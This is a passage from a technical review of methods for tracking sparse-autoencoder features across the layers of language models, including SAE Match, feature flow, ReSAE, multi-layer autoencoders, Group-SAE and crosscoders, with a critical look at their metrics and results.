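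In the three-latent example, the loosest rule matches two of the three latents at layer 8, each of the other rules matches one, and SAE Match pairs all three. The same two dictionaries therefore give a persistence rate of 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on the rule.

### Matching by activity

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. A latent for panic, for example, continued from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the latents at each layer appeared or disappeared by this standard, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

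This seems to contradict the Gemma results, where later layers matched better. Both results could be right, since the models and measures differ. But the threshold of 0.95 is very strict. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens. Its counterpart at the next layer is active at the same strength on 90% of those tokens and on no others, because a more specific latent has absorbed it on the rest. The correlation is then about √0.9, or 0.949, so the latent is counted as disappearing.

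Some of the turnover may also come from training, because many latents differ between two autoencoders trained on the same layer. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the lost latents' directions remained in what the next autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and found no evidence of this. They suggest the features may have split or merged.

Comparing when latents are active can reveal that several earlier latents are related to one later latent. One measure, necessity, is the share of a later latent's active tokens on which an earlier latent is also active. Two latents at layer 1, for the Baltic region and for Estonian names, were each active on at least 99.9% of the tokens that activated an Estonia latent at layer 2. A one-to-one match would leave one of them out. But rare latents may be active together on fewer than ten tokens in the sample, which is too few to rule out coincidence. The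 correlations were also only weakly related to what happened when the researchers removed the earlier latent.

### Feature flow

In feature flow, the method of Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, the aim is to find where a latent came from. They start with a latent in the residual stream after some layer and find its highest cosine with the columns of three other dictionaries. One dictionary is for the residual stream before that layer, and the others are for the outputs of the layer's attention module and MLP. The cosines determine the label:

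| Cosine with previous residual stream | Cosine with attention or MLP output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | translated (carried over) |
| high | high | processed (changed) |
| low | high | newborn |
| low | low | unexplained |

Several latents can share a predecessor, so this method can represent splitting. On layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, these nearest matches predicted the next layer better than one-to-one matches did. Folding barely changed which matches the one-to-one method found.

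The cutoffs for "high" and "low" vary by layer, which makes some labels debatable. In one path about particle physics, a latent at layer 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent and 0.30 with its nearest match in the previous residual stream. Laptev and colleagues call it "processed", but if 0.30 is low, it should be "newborn" under their rule.

They compared the labels with activity on web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. The cosines differed as expected between latents with different active predecessors, but the largest group of active latents had no active match. After layer 18, more latents had an active match only in the residual stream and fewer had one only in the MLP, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features.

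Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how well cosines identify the MLP's contribution. They studied triples in Pythia-160M, each containing a latent at layer 7, a latent in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target latent in the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the target. The effect was strong in 14.5% of all triples, and in 70% of those where the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7. A high cosine is therefore informative, but these high-cosine triples accounted for only 6% of the strong effects. In 88% of the triples with strong effects, neither earlier latent reached a cosine of 0.7 with the target. In a less complete test on Gemma-3-4B, this share was 54%.

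Droste and colleagues removed what the MLP added, not what the previous layer passed on, so these results do not mean that cosine matching misses 88% of persistent features. "Strong" means a change of at least two of the target's standard deviations, which can be small for a latent that is usually zero. A latent active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a change of 0.2 would count as strong. But the results cast doubt on the label "unexplained", which would apply to many latents that the MLP helps to activate.

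Laptev and colleagues also used the paths for steering. To suppress scientific topics, they chose ten latents, traced them through the model and kept the ones whose descriptions remained relevant. They had the model continue a sentence about theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini scored the text for topic and coherence. Weakening latents in all layers up to a chosen one worked better than weakening only the original ten. When they tried to promote topics such as weddings or religion, steering several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent.

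This shows that related latents at several layers can be useful together, but it is unclear whether the links between them mattered, because the multi-layer method also changed more latents, which the researchers had selected by meaning. A better control would steer the same number of latents at the same layers, but choose them by topic without using the paths.

### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

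Instead of matching latents after training, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to stop later autoencoders from relearning what earlier layers already contain. They choose several layers and fit an affine map from each chosen layer to the next:

x_12 ≈ A x_6 + c.

Ordinary regression on 500,000 tokens gives the matrix A and offset c of a linear map that predicts x_12 from x_6. The autoencoder for layer 12 is then trained only on the remainder, x_12 − (A x_6 + c). The reconstruction of x_12 is the map applied to the reconstruction of x_6, plus the reconstructed remainder.

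The maps explained a large fraction of the variance in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, and in Gemma 2 9B the fraction fell as the distance between layers grew. But at some layers of Pythia-1.4B, massive activations put most of the variance along a single direction, so a map could explain much of the variance there by predicting little more than the component along that direction.

ReSAEs reconstruct activation vectors less accurately than ordinary autoencoders, explaining 78–86% of the variance on Pythia-1.4B compared with 82–90%. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers simultaneously with reconstructions computed from the original model's activations, the ReSAE reconstructions worsened the model's predictions less. With k = 320, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model.

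In a harder test, each replacement changed the input to later autoencoders. On Pythia, ordinary autoencoders did better at low k, and ReSAEs did better at k = 160 and 320. On Gemma 2 9B, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74–1.09, which is about half the increase from ordinary autoencoders but still large.

The advantage may come partly from sharing information across layers. With four chosen layers, both methods use 4k active latents in total, but a ReSAE can use all of them to reconstruct the last layer, while an ordinary autoencoder can use only k. ReSAE latents also did better on sparse probing. Results were mixed on the two tests that zero latents, and Chanin had found those tests unreliable.

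A ReSAE leaves persistent features out of the later dictionary, even if their direction has changed, but it does not identify them. In the earlier quotation example, a map that sends u to w would predict the feature's new direction, which cosine matching would miss. But the map also predicts anything that correlates with the earlier layer. If legal text at layer 6 usually leads the model to represent formal tone at layer 12, subtracting the map's prediction will remove part of the formal tone, although that feature is new. The remainder is whatever an affine map cannot predict, so it only roughly matches what the later layers created.

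### Training latents to predict the next layer

Sparse-to-sparse learning, or S2S, makes the relationship between layers part of the training objective. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, first train a transcoder at each layer to predict the next layer's activation vector from a code with 64 active latents. In the second phase, they reduce this to 32 and work backwards from the output. The last layer learns to preserve the model's output probabilities. At every other layer t, the training program encodes x_t, decodes the result into a prediction of x_(t+1), and encodes that prediction with the next layer's encoder, which is now fixed. The loss is

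‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖²,

where ẑ_(t+1) is the code of the predicted vector and z_(t+1) is the code of the real one.

Kaneko and colleagues tested this on eight models. To measure how closely latents in adjacent layers are linked, they took the inner product of each latent's column with every encoder row at the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, the five largest links made up 54.5% of a latent's total for S2S and 23.1% for ordinary autoencoders. A control trained for as long as S2S but with the original objective reached 31.4%, so most of the gain comes from the new objective rather than longer training.

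Another test measured how well a linear map predicts the encoder's outputs at the next layer, before TopK sets most of them to zero. Across the eight models, the share of variance explained averaged 0.587 for S2S and about 0.31 for ordinary autoencoders. A control that used x_t itself as the prediction of x_(t+1) scored 0.323. Much of the apparent correspondence between separately trained dictionaries may therefore simply reflect how slowly the residual stream changes across layers.

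The absolute values are surprisingly low. An encoder with 16 times as many latents as dimensions normally preserves all the information in x, and Poduval and colleagues found that linear prediction worked well even between more distant layers. Kaneko and colleagues rescale every reading to the same variance, which may explain part of the difference. The comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute values.

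Individual latents also seem to correspond better with S2S. One language model described 50 latents per method and the latents most strongly linked to them, and another judged whether each pair of descriptions referred to the same concept. It judged that they did for 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of pairs from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% of random S2S pairs. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. A latent for reported speech split in two, and one for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

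Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective. This matters especially for persistence, because training favours latents that help to predict the next layer's code. The dictionary may therefore omit features that end at their layer, which would overstate how persistent the model's features are. Steering is a more independent test. S2S changed sentiment or improved truthfulness more than seven other methods did in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, when compared at the same overall change in output probabilities.

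### From similar directions to a persistent feature

Chance alignment between random directions is too weak to explain close matches. Among 16,384 random columns in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the best cosine with a given direction would typically be only about 0.08. But trained columns are not random, and if many latents in both dictionaries point partly along one dominant direction, they will have high cosines with one another even if the rest of each column represents something different. Shuffling the matches among the trained latents would account for such shared directions, because the shuffled pairs have them too.

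Similarity between layers is harder to rule out because a feature that persists across layers would also produce it. The residual stream can carry a direction forward even if the model no longer uses it. A close match between dictionary columns is therefore fairly good evidence that the direction is still available. If the matched features also activate on the same inputs, the direction is more likely to still carry the same information. Neither result shows that the feature has the same causal role in both layers.

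Removing the earlier latent and checking whether its match switches off only partly solves this problem. Laptev and colleagues found that removing the nearest match in an earlier dictionary switched off the later latent more often than removing a random one of the five nearest. But suppose the earlier latent adds s·d to the residual stream, and the later latent's encoder row is w. Removing the earlier latent takes s·d out of the stream, which lowers the later latent's pre-activation by s(w·d) even if the attention module and MLP in between don't respond to the feature.

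A test of causal role must measure effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies such a test in image models to feature matches between autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so passing by chance is rare. At layer 6 of the vision model DINOv2, 208 of 512 strong matches failed. If matches within the same layer fail this often, a failed test between layers is weak evidence that the feature changed.

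## One dictionary for several layers

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on several layers at once. They take a token's activation vectors at layers 1 to L and treat them as L separate training examples, so that

x_l = D z_l + error

at every layer l. The code z_l varies from layer to layer, but the dictionary D does not. Latent 500 therefore has the same column at layer 8 as at layer 9, and to see whether it persists at a token, one only has to check whether it is active at both layers.

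A shared dictionary works for features that keep their direction. In the earlier quotation example, where the feature moves from u to w at layer 8, it would need one latent for each direction. The feature would seem to end at layer 8 and a new one to begin there, and the latent for u would become active again for numbered lists at layer 11.

One latent can still represent a feature whose direction changes slightly between layers. Suppose a feature's directions at two layers have a cosine of 0.9. A single column halfway between them has a cosine of 0.975 with each and leaves about 5% of the feature's squared strength unexplained. Two columns would remove this error but require an extra latent, so a small dictionary may use one latent for both directions while a large dictionary uses two.

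### A single dictionary for BERT

This design goes back to *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), in which Yun, Chen and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers of BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They reasoned that a single dictionary could serve every layer because the residual stream is a running sum. They used FISTA, rather than an encoder, to find a non-negative sparse code for each vector, then adjusted the dictionary to fit those codes better, and repeated the two steps. They also gave common words less weight so that words like "the" wouldn't dominate the dictionary.

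To see at what depth a latent mattered, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest strengths at each layer. Latents for one sense of a word tended to peak in early layers and then decline slowly. Most latents for patterns across a phrase or sentence peaked after layer 6. Because the averages changed fairly smoothly across layers, the researchers concluded that strong early features last to the end of the model but gradually lose weight as other features appear.

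At the lowest layer, one latent was active on the word "left" in several senses, including the left hand. By layer 4, its strongest activations were all on the verb, in the sense of "departed". A classifier that used only this latent's strength at layer 4 could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The comparison somewhat favours the latent, since its classifier only had to deal with one word.

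Another latent responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". These made up 95.5% of its 200 strongest activations at layer 10 and 64.5% at layer 8, but none at layers 4 and 6, where parentheses and numbers seemed to activate it. Yun and colleagues think the model builds the pattern gradually from these parts. But two different features that had similar directions at different layers would produce the same figures.

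The smooth curves also don't show that a feature persists at any particular token, because the 1,000 largest strengths at layer 4 and the 1,000 largest at layer 5 could come from entirely different texts.

### The multi-layer autoencoder

Lawson and colleagues trained a single TopK autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. They worked mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and their standard setup had 64 times as many latents as dimensions. The limit of k = 32 applied to each layer separately, so a token in a 24-layer model had 24 codes with 32 active latents each. The researchers rescaled every activation vector before encoding it because the vectors get longer with depth. They also measured the error as a share of the variance to keep later layers from dominating the loss.

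They had first tried joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector. They gave this up because a single code for all layers cannot show at which layer a feature is active. (Crosscoders also use a single code, but give each latent a separate direction at each layer.)

A multi-layer autoencoder takes about as much compute to train as L single-layer ones on the same text, because it still has to process every vector. Its advantage is that all layers share one list of latents. Sharing seems to reduce accuracy only a little. In a comparison on the three smallest Pythia models, which left out the last layer, single-layer autoencoders did best on the layer they were trained on, but the multi-layer autoencoder came close at each layer. The multi-layer autoencoder left 8–11% of the variance unexplained on the Pythia models, 21% on Gemma 2 2B and 30% on Llama 3.2 3B. Substituting its reconstructions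 raised the language model's loss by 1.48 on Gemma, compared with 0.40–0.57 on Pythia, so the Pythia results are probably more reliable.

Lawson and colleagues expected a latent that became active at a token to stay active at later layers, since information stays in the residual stream unless a layer removes it. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. But on a single prompt, most were active at only one layer, which varied with the text.

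### Two variance ratios

To put numbers on this, they turned each latent's activity into a probability distribution over layers. For latent j at token t, the probability of layer l is the latent's share of activity there:

P(l | t, j) = z_j(t, l) / (z_j(t, 1) + … + z_j(t, L)),

where z_j(t, l) is the strength of latent j at token t and layer l. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. Averaging the distributions over all the tokens where a latent is active gives a distribution for that latent. Averaging those over latents gives one for the whole dictionary.

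The two ratios are then

across tokens = (average variance for one latent) / (variance for the whole dictionary)

within a token = (average variance for one latent at one token) / (average variance for one latent).

For example, an eight-layer model might have a dictionary of two latents, A and B, each active on two tokens. On one token, A is equally active at layers 1 and 2, so its mean layer is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25. On the other, it is equally active at layers 5 and 6, so its mean is 5.5 and its variance is again 0.25. Both means are 2 away from their average, so A's variance over both tokens is 0.25 + 2² = 4.25. B is equally active at layers 3 and 4 on one token and at layers 7 and 8 on the other, so its variance over both tokens is also 4.25. Together, A and B cover the eight layers evenly, so the variance for the whole dictionary is 5.25. The ratio of each latent's variance over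 both tokens to the dictionary's variance is 4.25/5.25 = 0.81, and the ratio of its variance on one token to its variance over both is 0.25/4.25 = 0.06.

Other patterns give very different ratios:

| Where the latents are active | Across tokens | Within a token |
|---|---|---|
| A at layers 1–4 and B at layers 5–8, on every token | 0.24 | 1 |
| A and B at all eight layers, on every token | 1 | 1 |
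| A at 1–2 or 5–6 and B at 3–4 or 7–8, depending on the token | 0.81 | 0.06 |

If features switched on and stayed on, the ratio within a token should be fairly high. Lawson and colleagues found ratios of 54–88% across tokens and roughly 1–10% within a token. This pattern is closest to the bottom row. Latents were active at more layers in larger models, where the activation vectors at adjacent layers are also more alike.

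The ratio within a token can be low even when latents are active at more than one layer. In the bottom row, both latents are active at two consecutive layers on every token. In deeper models, even longer runs would barely raise the ratio, because variance depends on the square of a run's length. If activity covers a 24-layer model evenly, the variance for the whole dictionary is about 48. With a ratio of 80% across tokens, the average variance for one latent is about 38. Latents active at five consecutive layers on every token would have a variance of 2 within each token, so the ratio within a token would be only 5%. Runs of that length would fit the SAE Match results on Gemma 2 2B, where the descriptions of matched latents stayed similar for about five layers. The plots for single prompts are better evidence that many latents are active at just one layer.

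The effect of dictionary size is also unclear. In larger dictionaries, the ratio across tokens was higher, which suggests that latents were less tied to particular layers. But the latents' distributions over layers had lower entropy, which suggests the opposite.

### Is it drift?

Lawson and colleagues think representation drift is a major reason why latents don't stay active. They tested one version of this idea with the tuned lens, a method that Belrose and colleagues had developed for reading a model's predictions from its earlier layers. It learns an affine map for each layer that translates the activation vector into the coordinates of the last layer:

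x′_l = x_l + W_l x_l + b_l.

Lawson and colleagues gave the autoencoder x′_l instead of x_l and applied the inverse map to its output. If each layer stored the same features in its own coordinates, the map should have made the latents active at many more layers.

It had only a modest effect. On single prompts, activity spread over somewhat more layers. The ratio across tokens fell to 37–41%, and the ratio within a token rose. Part of that rise may be arithmetic, because the average variance for one latent is the numerator of the ratio across tokens and the denominator of the ratio within a token. Halving that variance would double the ratio within a token even if nothing changed at individual tokens.

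This is inconclusive evidence against a simple change of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues trained the maps to produce the model's final predictions from earlier layers, so the maps may distort features that have little effect on the next token. A single affine map also cannot move each feature independently when there are more features than dimensions.

Drift alone would not explain both ratios. If each feature changed direction from layer to layer but followed the same path on every token, each column would fit its feature at only one depth, and the ratio across tokens would be close to zero, not 54–88%. Something must also vary from token to token. The model may compute the same feature at different depths on different tokens. The word "snake" immediately shows that the text is about an animal, but at the word "it", an attention module first has to bring that information from an earlier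 token.

A latent can also become inactive while its feature is still present. Suppose a component has strength 2 in a vector of length 10 at one layer, and no later layer changes it. If the vector has grown to length 40 ten layers later, the component will be a quarter as strong after rescaling as it was at the earlier layer, and it may no longer be among the 32 largest readings. Lawson and colleagues mention the growing changes to the residual stream as a possible second cause. Projecting the later vectors onto the latent's column before rescaling would help show whether the component was still there.

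The researchers checked whether the dictionary contained several near-copies of the same latent for use at different layers. Compared with an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies, few pairs of its columns had a high cosine similarity. But this check would miss copies whose directions had drifted far apart.

### Choosing one layer per token

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RouteSAE, which also uses one dictionary for several layers but decodes only one layer for each token. A small router adds up the token's activation vectors from all the layers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get one score per layer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The router then picks the most probable layer, multiplies its vector by that probability, and passes the result to a TopK autoencoder.

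On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the router could choose among layers from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. At k = 64, RouteSAE had 22.5% more interpretable latents than baseline autoencoders trained on a single layer, and a 22.3% higher interpretability score. A control that weighted every layer equally sometimes had even more interpretable latents, but its count fell faster as k increased. Much of the increase in interpretable latents may therefore come from training on several layers rather than from choosing the right one.

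Shi and colleagues interpret the router's choice as the layer where the relevant feature is strongest. But the training loss measures only how well the autoencoder rebuilds the scaled vector, so the router may learn to pick layers that are easy to reconstruct. Scaling creates another problem, because halving the chosen probability halves the vector and makes the squared error about four times smaller. Since RouteSAE decodes only one layer per token, it also cannot show whether a feature persists across layers at that token.

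### One autoencoder per group of layers

A dictionary for the whole model has to serve layers that may have little in common. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one autoencoder for each group of similar layers, mainly to save computing power. It defines the distance between two layers as the average angle between their activation vectors divided by 180 degrees, so 0.5 means perpendicular. The method starts with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combined group would have the smallest distance between its two most distant layers.

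To choose the number of groups, they take the largest distance within each group and average it across groups. They use the smallest number of groups for which this average is below 0.2, or 36 degrees, because reconstruction worsened faster above that threshold. For Pythia-160M, five groups give 0.231 and six give 0.179, so they use six. The groups are layers 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10, and the last layer needs its own autoencoder. Some groups can exceed the threshold even when the average is below it. Layer 2 is alone in its group and contributes zero, so the other five groups average about 0.215.

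Each group's autoencoder trains on a billion activation vectors, the same number as an ordinary autoencoder, but each vector comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. If computing the activation vectors costs A and training one autoencoder costs T, the total cost falls from A + LT for L layers to A + GT for G groups. Ghilardi and colleagues compared this with spending the same amount on a smaller autoencoder for each layer:

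| Model | Groups | Computing saved | Unexplained variance, grouped | Unexplained variance, small | Increase in loss, grouped | Increase in loss, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 | 6.01% | 7.37% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 | 5.94% | 7.10% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 | 6.43% | 8.10% |

Full-size autoencoders for every layer did better than either. Their unexplained variance was about 0.015 lower than the grouped autoencoders', and their increase in loss was about 0.6 percentage points lower. Grouping therefore leaves roughly 9–16% more variance unexplained, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that grouping does not compromise reconstruction quality, though it may be a good trade for half the computing power. Automated interpretability scores, based on 64 latents from each autoencoder, were about the same.

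Grouping layers by angle seems to matter less than grouping them at all. Groups of nearly equal size had slightly higher unexplained variance on all three models, but on Pythia-160M they increased the loss by 5.40%, less than the angle-based groups did. Ghilardi and colleagues didn't test training a full-size autoencoder for every layer on about half as many tokens, which would have taken roughly the same compute. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage over small autoencoders comes from sharing between layers and how much from having more latents.

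The grouped autoencoders also provide some evidence about persistence. In totals over a million tokens, latents were typically most active at one layer in the group but also active at neighbouring layers, especially in larger models. These totals correspond to Lawson and colleagues' ratio across tokens, so they don't show that latents stay active from layer to layer at the same token.

### Starting from a neighbouring layer

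Researchers can also use the weights of an autoencoder trained at one layer as the starting point for training at the next. In separate work from 2024, Ghilardi and other colleagues found that this transfer works forwards and backwards through a model. When an autoencoder is applied to another layer without further training, its reconstructions get worse as the angle between the layers' activation vectors increases. But the similarity between layers doesn't always fall smoothly with the distance between them. When Lawson and colleagues tested single-layer autoencoders on other layers of Pythia-410m, they saw a sharp change in reconstruction error between the autoencoders trained on layers 4 and 5.

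With transfer, latent 500 at layer 9 starts as a copy of latent 500 at layer 8, which makes the two dictionaries easy to compare. But similarity between them is then weak evidence that the feature persisted, because further training may have left the column near its starting point. Good scores at the new layer wouldn't rule this out, since Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen autoencoders also scored well. A useful control would be to continue training the original autoencoder on layer 8 for the same number of tokens. If the columns moved much further when training switched to layer 9, the difference would reflect a change between the layers.

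Direct copying assumes that both layers use the same coordinates. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues avoid this assumption for transfers between models by fitting an affine map from one model's residual stream to another's. They use the map to transfer an autoencoder's weights, so that researchers can train an autoencoder on a small model and then use less compute to train one on a large model. The same method could in principle link two layers of one model. The same latent could then represent a feature whose direction changes between layers, as long as a single affine map described the change for all features.

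## Crosscoders and their single sparse code for many layers

Unlike an affine map, which applies the same rule to every feature, a crosscoder gives each latent its own direction at every layer. One latent can therefore change direction across layers while another keeps the same one. The layers share only the sparse code, which gives each latent a single strength for all layers. Lindsey and colleagues call the results in their 2024 note on crosscoders preliminary.

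### Encoder, decoder and loss

A crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix for each layer. It multiplies each activation vector by the matrix for its layer, adds up the results and applies a single ReLU:

z = ReLU(W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2 + … + W_L x_L + b).

Each layer also has its own dictionary, which rebuilds that layer's activation vector from the shared code:

x̂_l = D_l z + c_l.

An ordinary autoencoder trained on all L vectors joined end to end would have the same encoder and decoder. The main difference is in the sparsity penalty. If d_(l,i) is the column of latent i at layer l, the loss is

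Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i (‖d_(1,i)‖ + ‖d_(2,i)‖ + … + ‖d_(L,i)‖).

Lindsey and colleagues rescale the activation vectors of each layer separately before training.

In the earlier quotation example, the feature has strength 3 and lies along u at layer 4 and along w from layer 8 onwards, while layer 11 reuses u for numbered lists. Suppose a crosscoder covers layers 4, 8, 10 and 11. One latent can represent quotations with the columns u, w, w and w. Another can represent numbered lists with the column u at layer 11 and zeros at the other three layers. If a token is inside both a quotation and a numbered list, and the list feature also has strength 3, the four activation vectors are 3u, 3w, 3w and 3w + 3u. These two latents, each active at strength 3, reconstruct all four vectors exactly.

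To compute the strength of the quotation latent, the encoder could average the readings from all four layers:

¼(u·x_4 + w·x_8 + w·x_10 + w·x_11) = 3.

It could also use w·x_8 alone, which gives the same strength and loss. The layers a latent rebuilds can therefore differ from the layers it depends on. Demou and colleagues found that latents in standard crosscoders depend on only about two layers on average.

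### Why the penalty adds up the lengths

Templeton and colleagues' penalty for a single layer multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its column. But a crosscoder latent has L columns, so there is more than one way to combine their lengths. Lindsey and colleagues add them. The obvious alternative treats the L columns as one long vector and uses its length,

√(‖d_(1,i)‖² + ‖d_(2,i)‖² + … + ‖d_(L,i)‖²).

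In the quotation example, every nonzero column has length 1 and both latents have strength 3, so the penalties are:

| Latent | Sum of lengths | Length of the joined vector | Separate autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list, in one layer | 3λ | 3λ | 3λ |
| Quotation, in four layers | 12λ | 6λ | 12λ |

With the sum, the quotation latent adds the same penalty as four latents in four separate autoencoders, so a crosscoder's loss is directly comparable with the total loss of the separate autoencoders. With the alternative, merging four latents would reduce the penalty by 50%, and merging 16 would reduce it by 75%. The crosscoder's loss would then be lower even if its reconstructions were no better.

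The alternative also favours latents that extend over many layers. Suppose a latent contributes a vector of length 4 at layer 8, its true contribution at layer 9 has length 0.1, and λ is 0.2. Under the sum, the penalty shortens the contribution at layer 9 by λ/2, to zero. Under the alternative, including the full 0.1 increases the combined length only from 4 to about 4.001, so training would keep a contribution of about 0.098.

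The same formulas work when the L activation vectors come from different models, or from checkpoints saved during one model's training, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and *Learning to Read Out* (2026). In early comparisons between models, Lindsey and colleagues found that the sum gave a mix of shared and model-specific latents, while the alternative gave mostly shared ones. They used the sum in all their reported experiments, but they note that the alternative better balances reconstruction error against the number of active latents in the whole model. It may therefore be preferable when layer-specific features don't matter.

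The sum can also make a weak feature look absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* examined crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It found that the L1 loss can make a concept seem unique to the chat model when both models represent it, and that the standard crosscoder was heavily affected. The same error could occur between layers. In the example above, the feature would seem to end at layer 8 although it is still weakly present at layer 9. A column of zeros is therefore only weak evidence that a feature is absent from a layer.

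### From thirteen latents to three

Lindsey and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why merging latents across layers might be useful. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer L to layer L+4. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, which is active only when both of the others are and is still present at layer L+4.

Separate autoencoders would need a latent for each feature at each layer where it is present. Features 1 and 2 need five latents each and feature 3 needs three, for a total of 13. A causal diagram would need ten arrows just to connect each feature to itself at the next layer, plus two arrows for each of the two layers that compute feature 3. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, with one arrow to feature 3 from each of features 1 and 2.

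This could make it much easier to trace a model's computations. If a latent that starts at layer 10 depends on one that starts at layer 1, a researcher can link the two directly instead of following copies of the earlier latent through nine autoencoders. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that this simplified account of cause and effect probably differs from what happens in the model. In the quotation example, a crosscoder latent that starts at layer 4 would also account for the component along w at layer 8. The diagram would then leave out the MLP that erased u and wrote w, even though the model needs it to make this change.

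### Which layers a latent can read and rebuild

The crosscoder described so far is called acausal because later layers can affect how it reconstructs earlier ones. At the word "it" in the earlier snake example, a latent for snakes could detect the snake at layer 10 and add a snake component to the reconstruction of layer 2, where this information was not yet present.

Other versions restrict the layers that each latent can use:

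| Version | Layers the latent reads | What it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all | all layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Locally masked | a window of K layers | the same K layers |

A weakly causal snake latent that reads layer 2 would stay inactive on the token "it", so the crosscoder would need another latent that starts at a later layer. Strictly causal models, such as cross-layer transcoders, predict the outputs of later components and do not reconstruct the layer they read.

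### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether crosscoders find structure that layers share by training acausal crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and comparing them with sets of 18 separate autoencoders. Both used the same λ. For each amount of training compute, they varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best combination.

For the same total number of latents, crosscoders had a much lower loss than separate autoencoders trained on each layer. This suggests that the layers contain a lot of repeated structure, which separate autoencoders have to learn again at each layer. A crosscoder can represent this structure once and use the remaining latents for other features.

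However, each crosscoder latent takes more compute to train. A crosscoder on 18 layers has 18 encoder rows and 18 decoder columns per latent, while a separate autoencoder has one of each. A set of 18 autoencoders with 1,000 latents each therefore needs about one eighteenth of the compute per training step that a crosscoder with the same total of 18,000 latents needs. At large compute budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. If both trained for similar numbers of steps, the crosscoders must have reached that loss with about a ninth as many latents.

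Crosscoders did much better than separate autoencoders when Lindsey and colleagues counted active latents over the whole model, an advantage they called dramatic. A crosscoder latent with columns at all 18 layers counts once, whereas 18 matching latents in separate autoencoders count 18 times. This count is fair if one strength can describe the feature at every layer. If it can't, the reconstruction error rises, so the researchers compared the counts together with the error. *Crosscoder*, an informal set of reading notes on the work, puts the reduction at 15 to 40 times. Merging identical latents across 18 layers could reduce the count by at most 18 times, so the upper figure would need another explanation.

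In principle, researchers could get a similar reduction by grouping the latents of separate autoencoders after training. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because training is partly random, and the low agreement between autoencoders from separate training runs on the same layer supports this expectation. But they did not compare crosscoders with a matching method such as SAE Match.

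The weakly causal version was slightly less compute-efficient than separate autoencoders and slightly more efficient than the acausal crosscoder. It needed three to four times as many latents to match the acausal crosscoder's performance. Some of the extra latents may represent features that begin at different layers on different tokens, such as the snake feature, which begins at one layer on "snake" and at another on "it". Lindsey and colleagues think that code designed for sparse calculations could make weakly causal crosscoders more compute-efficient than separate autoencoders, because these crosscoders use most of their compute for decoding and most latents are inactive.

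With local masking, the loss fell roughly in a straight line as the window size K rose from 1 to all 18 layers, so no window size stood out as best. If most features lasted for about five layers, the loss should have fallen quickly until K reached 5 and only slightly after that. This suggests that features vary widely in how many layers they cover, though the loss alone doesn't measure how long any one feature lasts. A locally masked crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller, unmasked one that took the same compute to train.

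### Later comparisons and releases

Demou and colleagues compared crosscoders with per-layer autoencoders at eight points in the middle layers of four models. Their crosscoders had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. The standard crosscoder left more variance unexplained on every model:

| Model | Per-layer autoencoders | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.4% | 13.0% |
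| Pythia-410M | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.0% | 21.9% |

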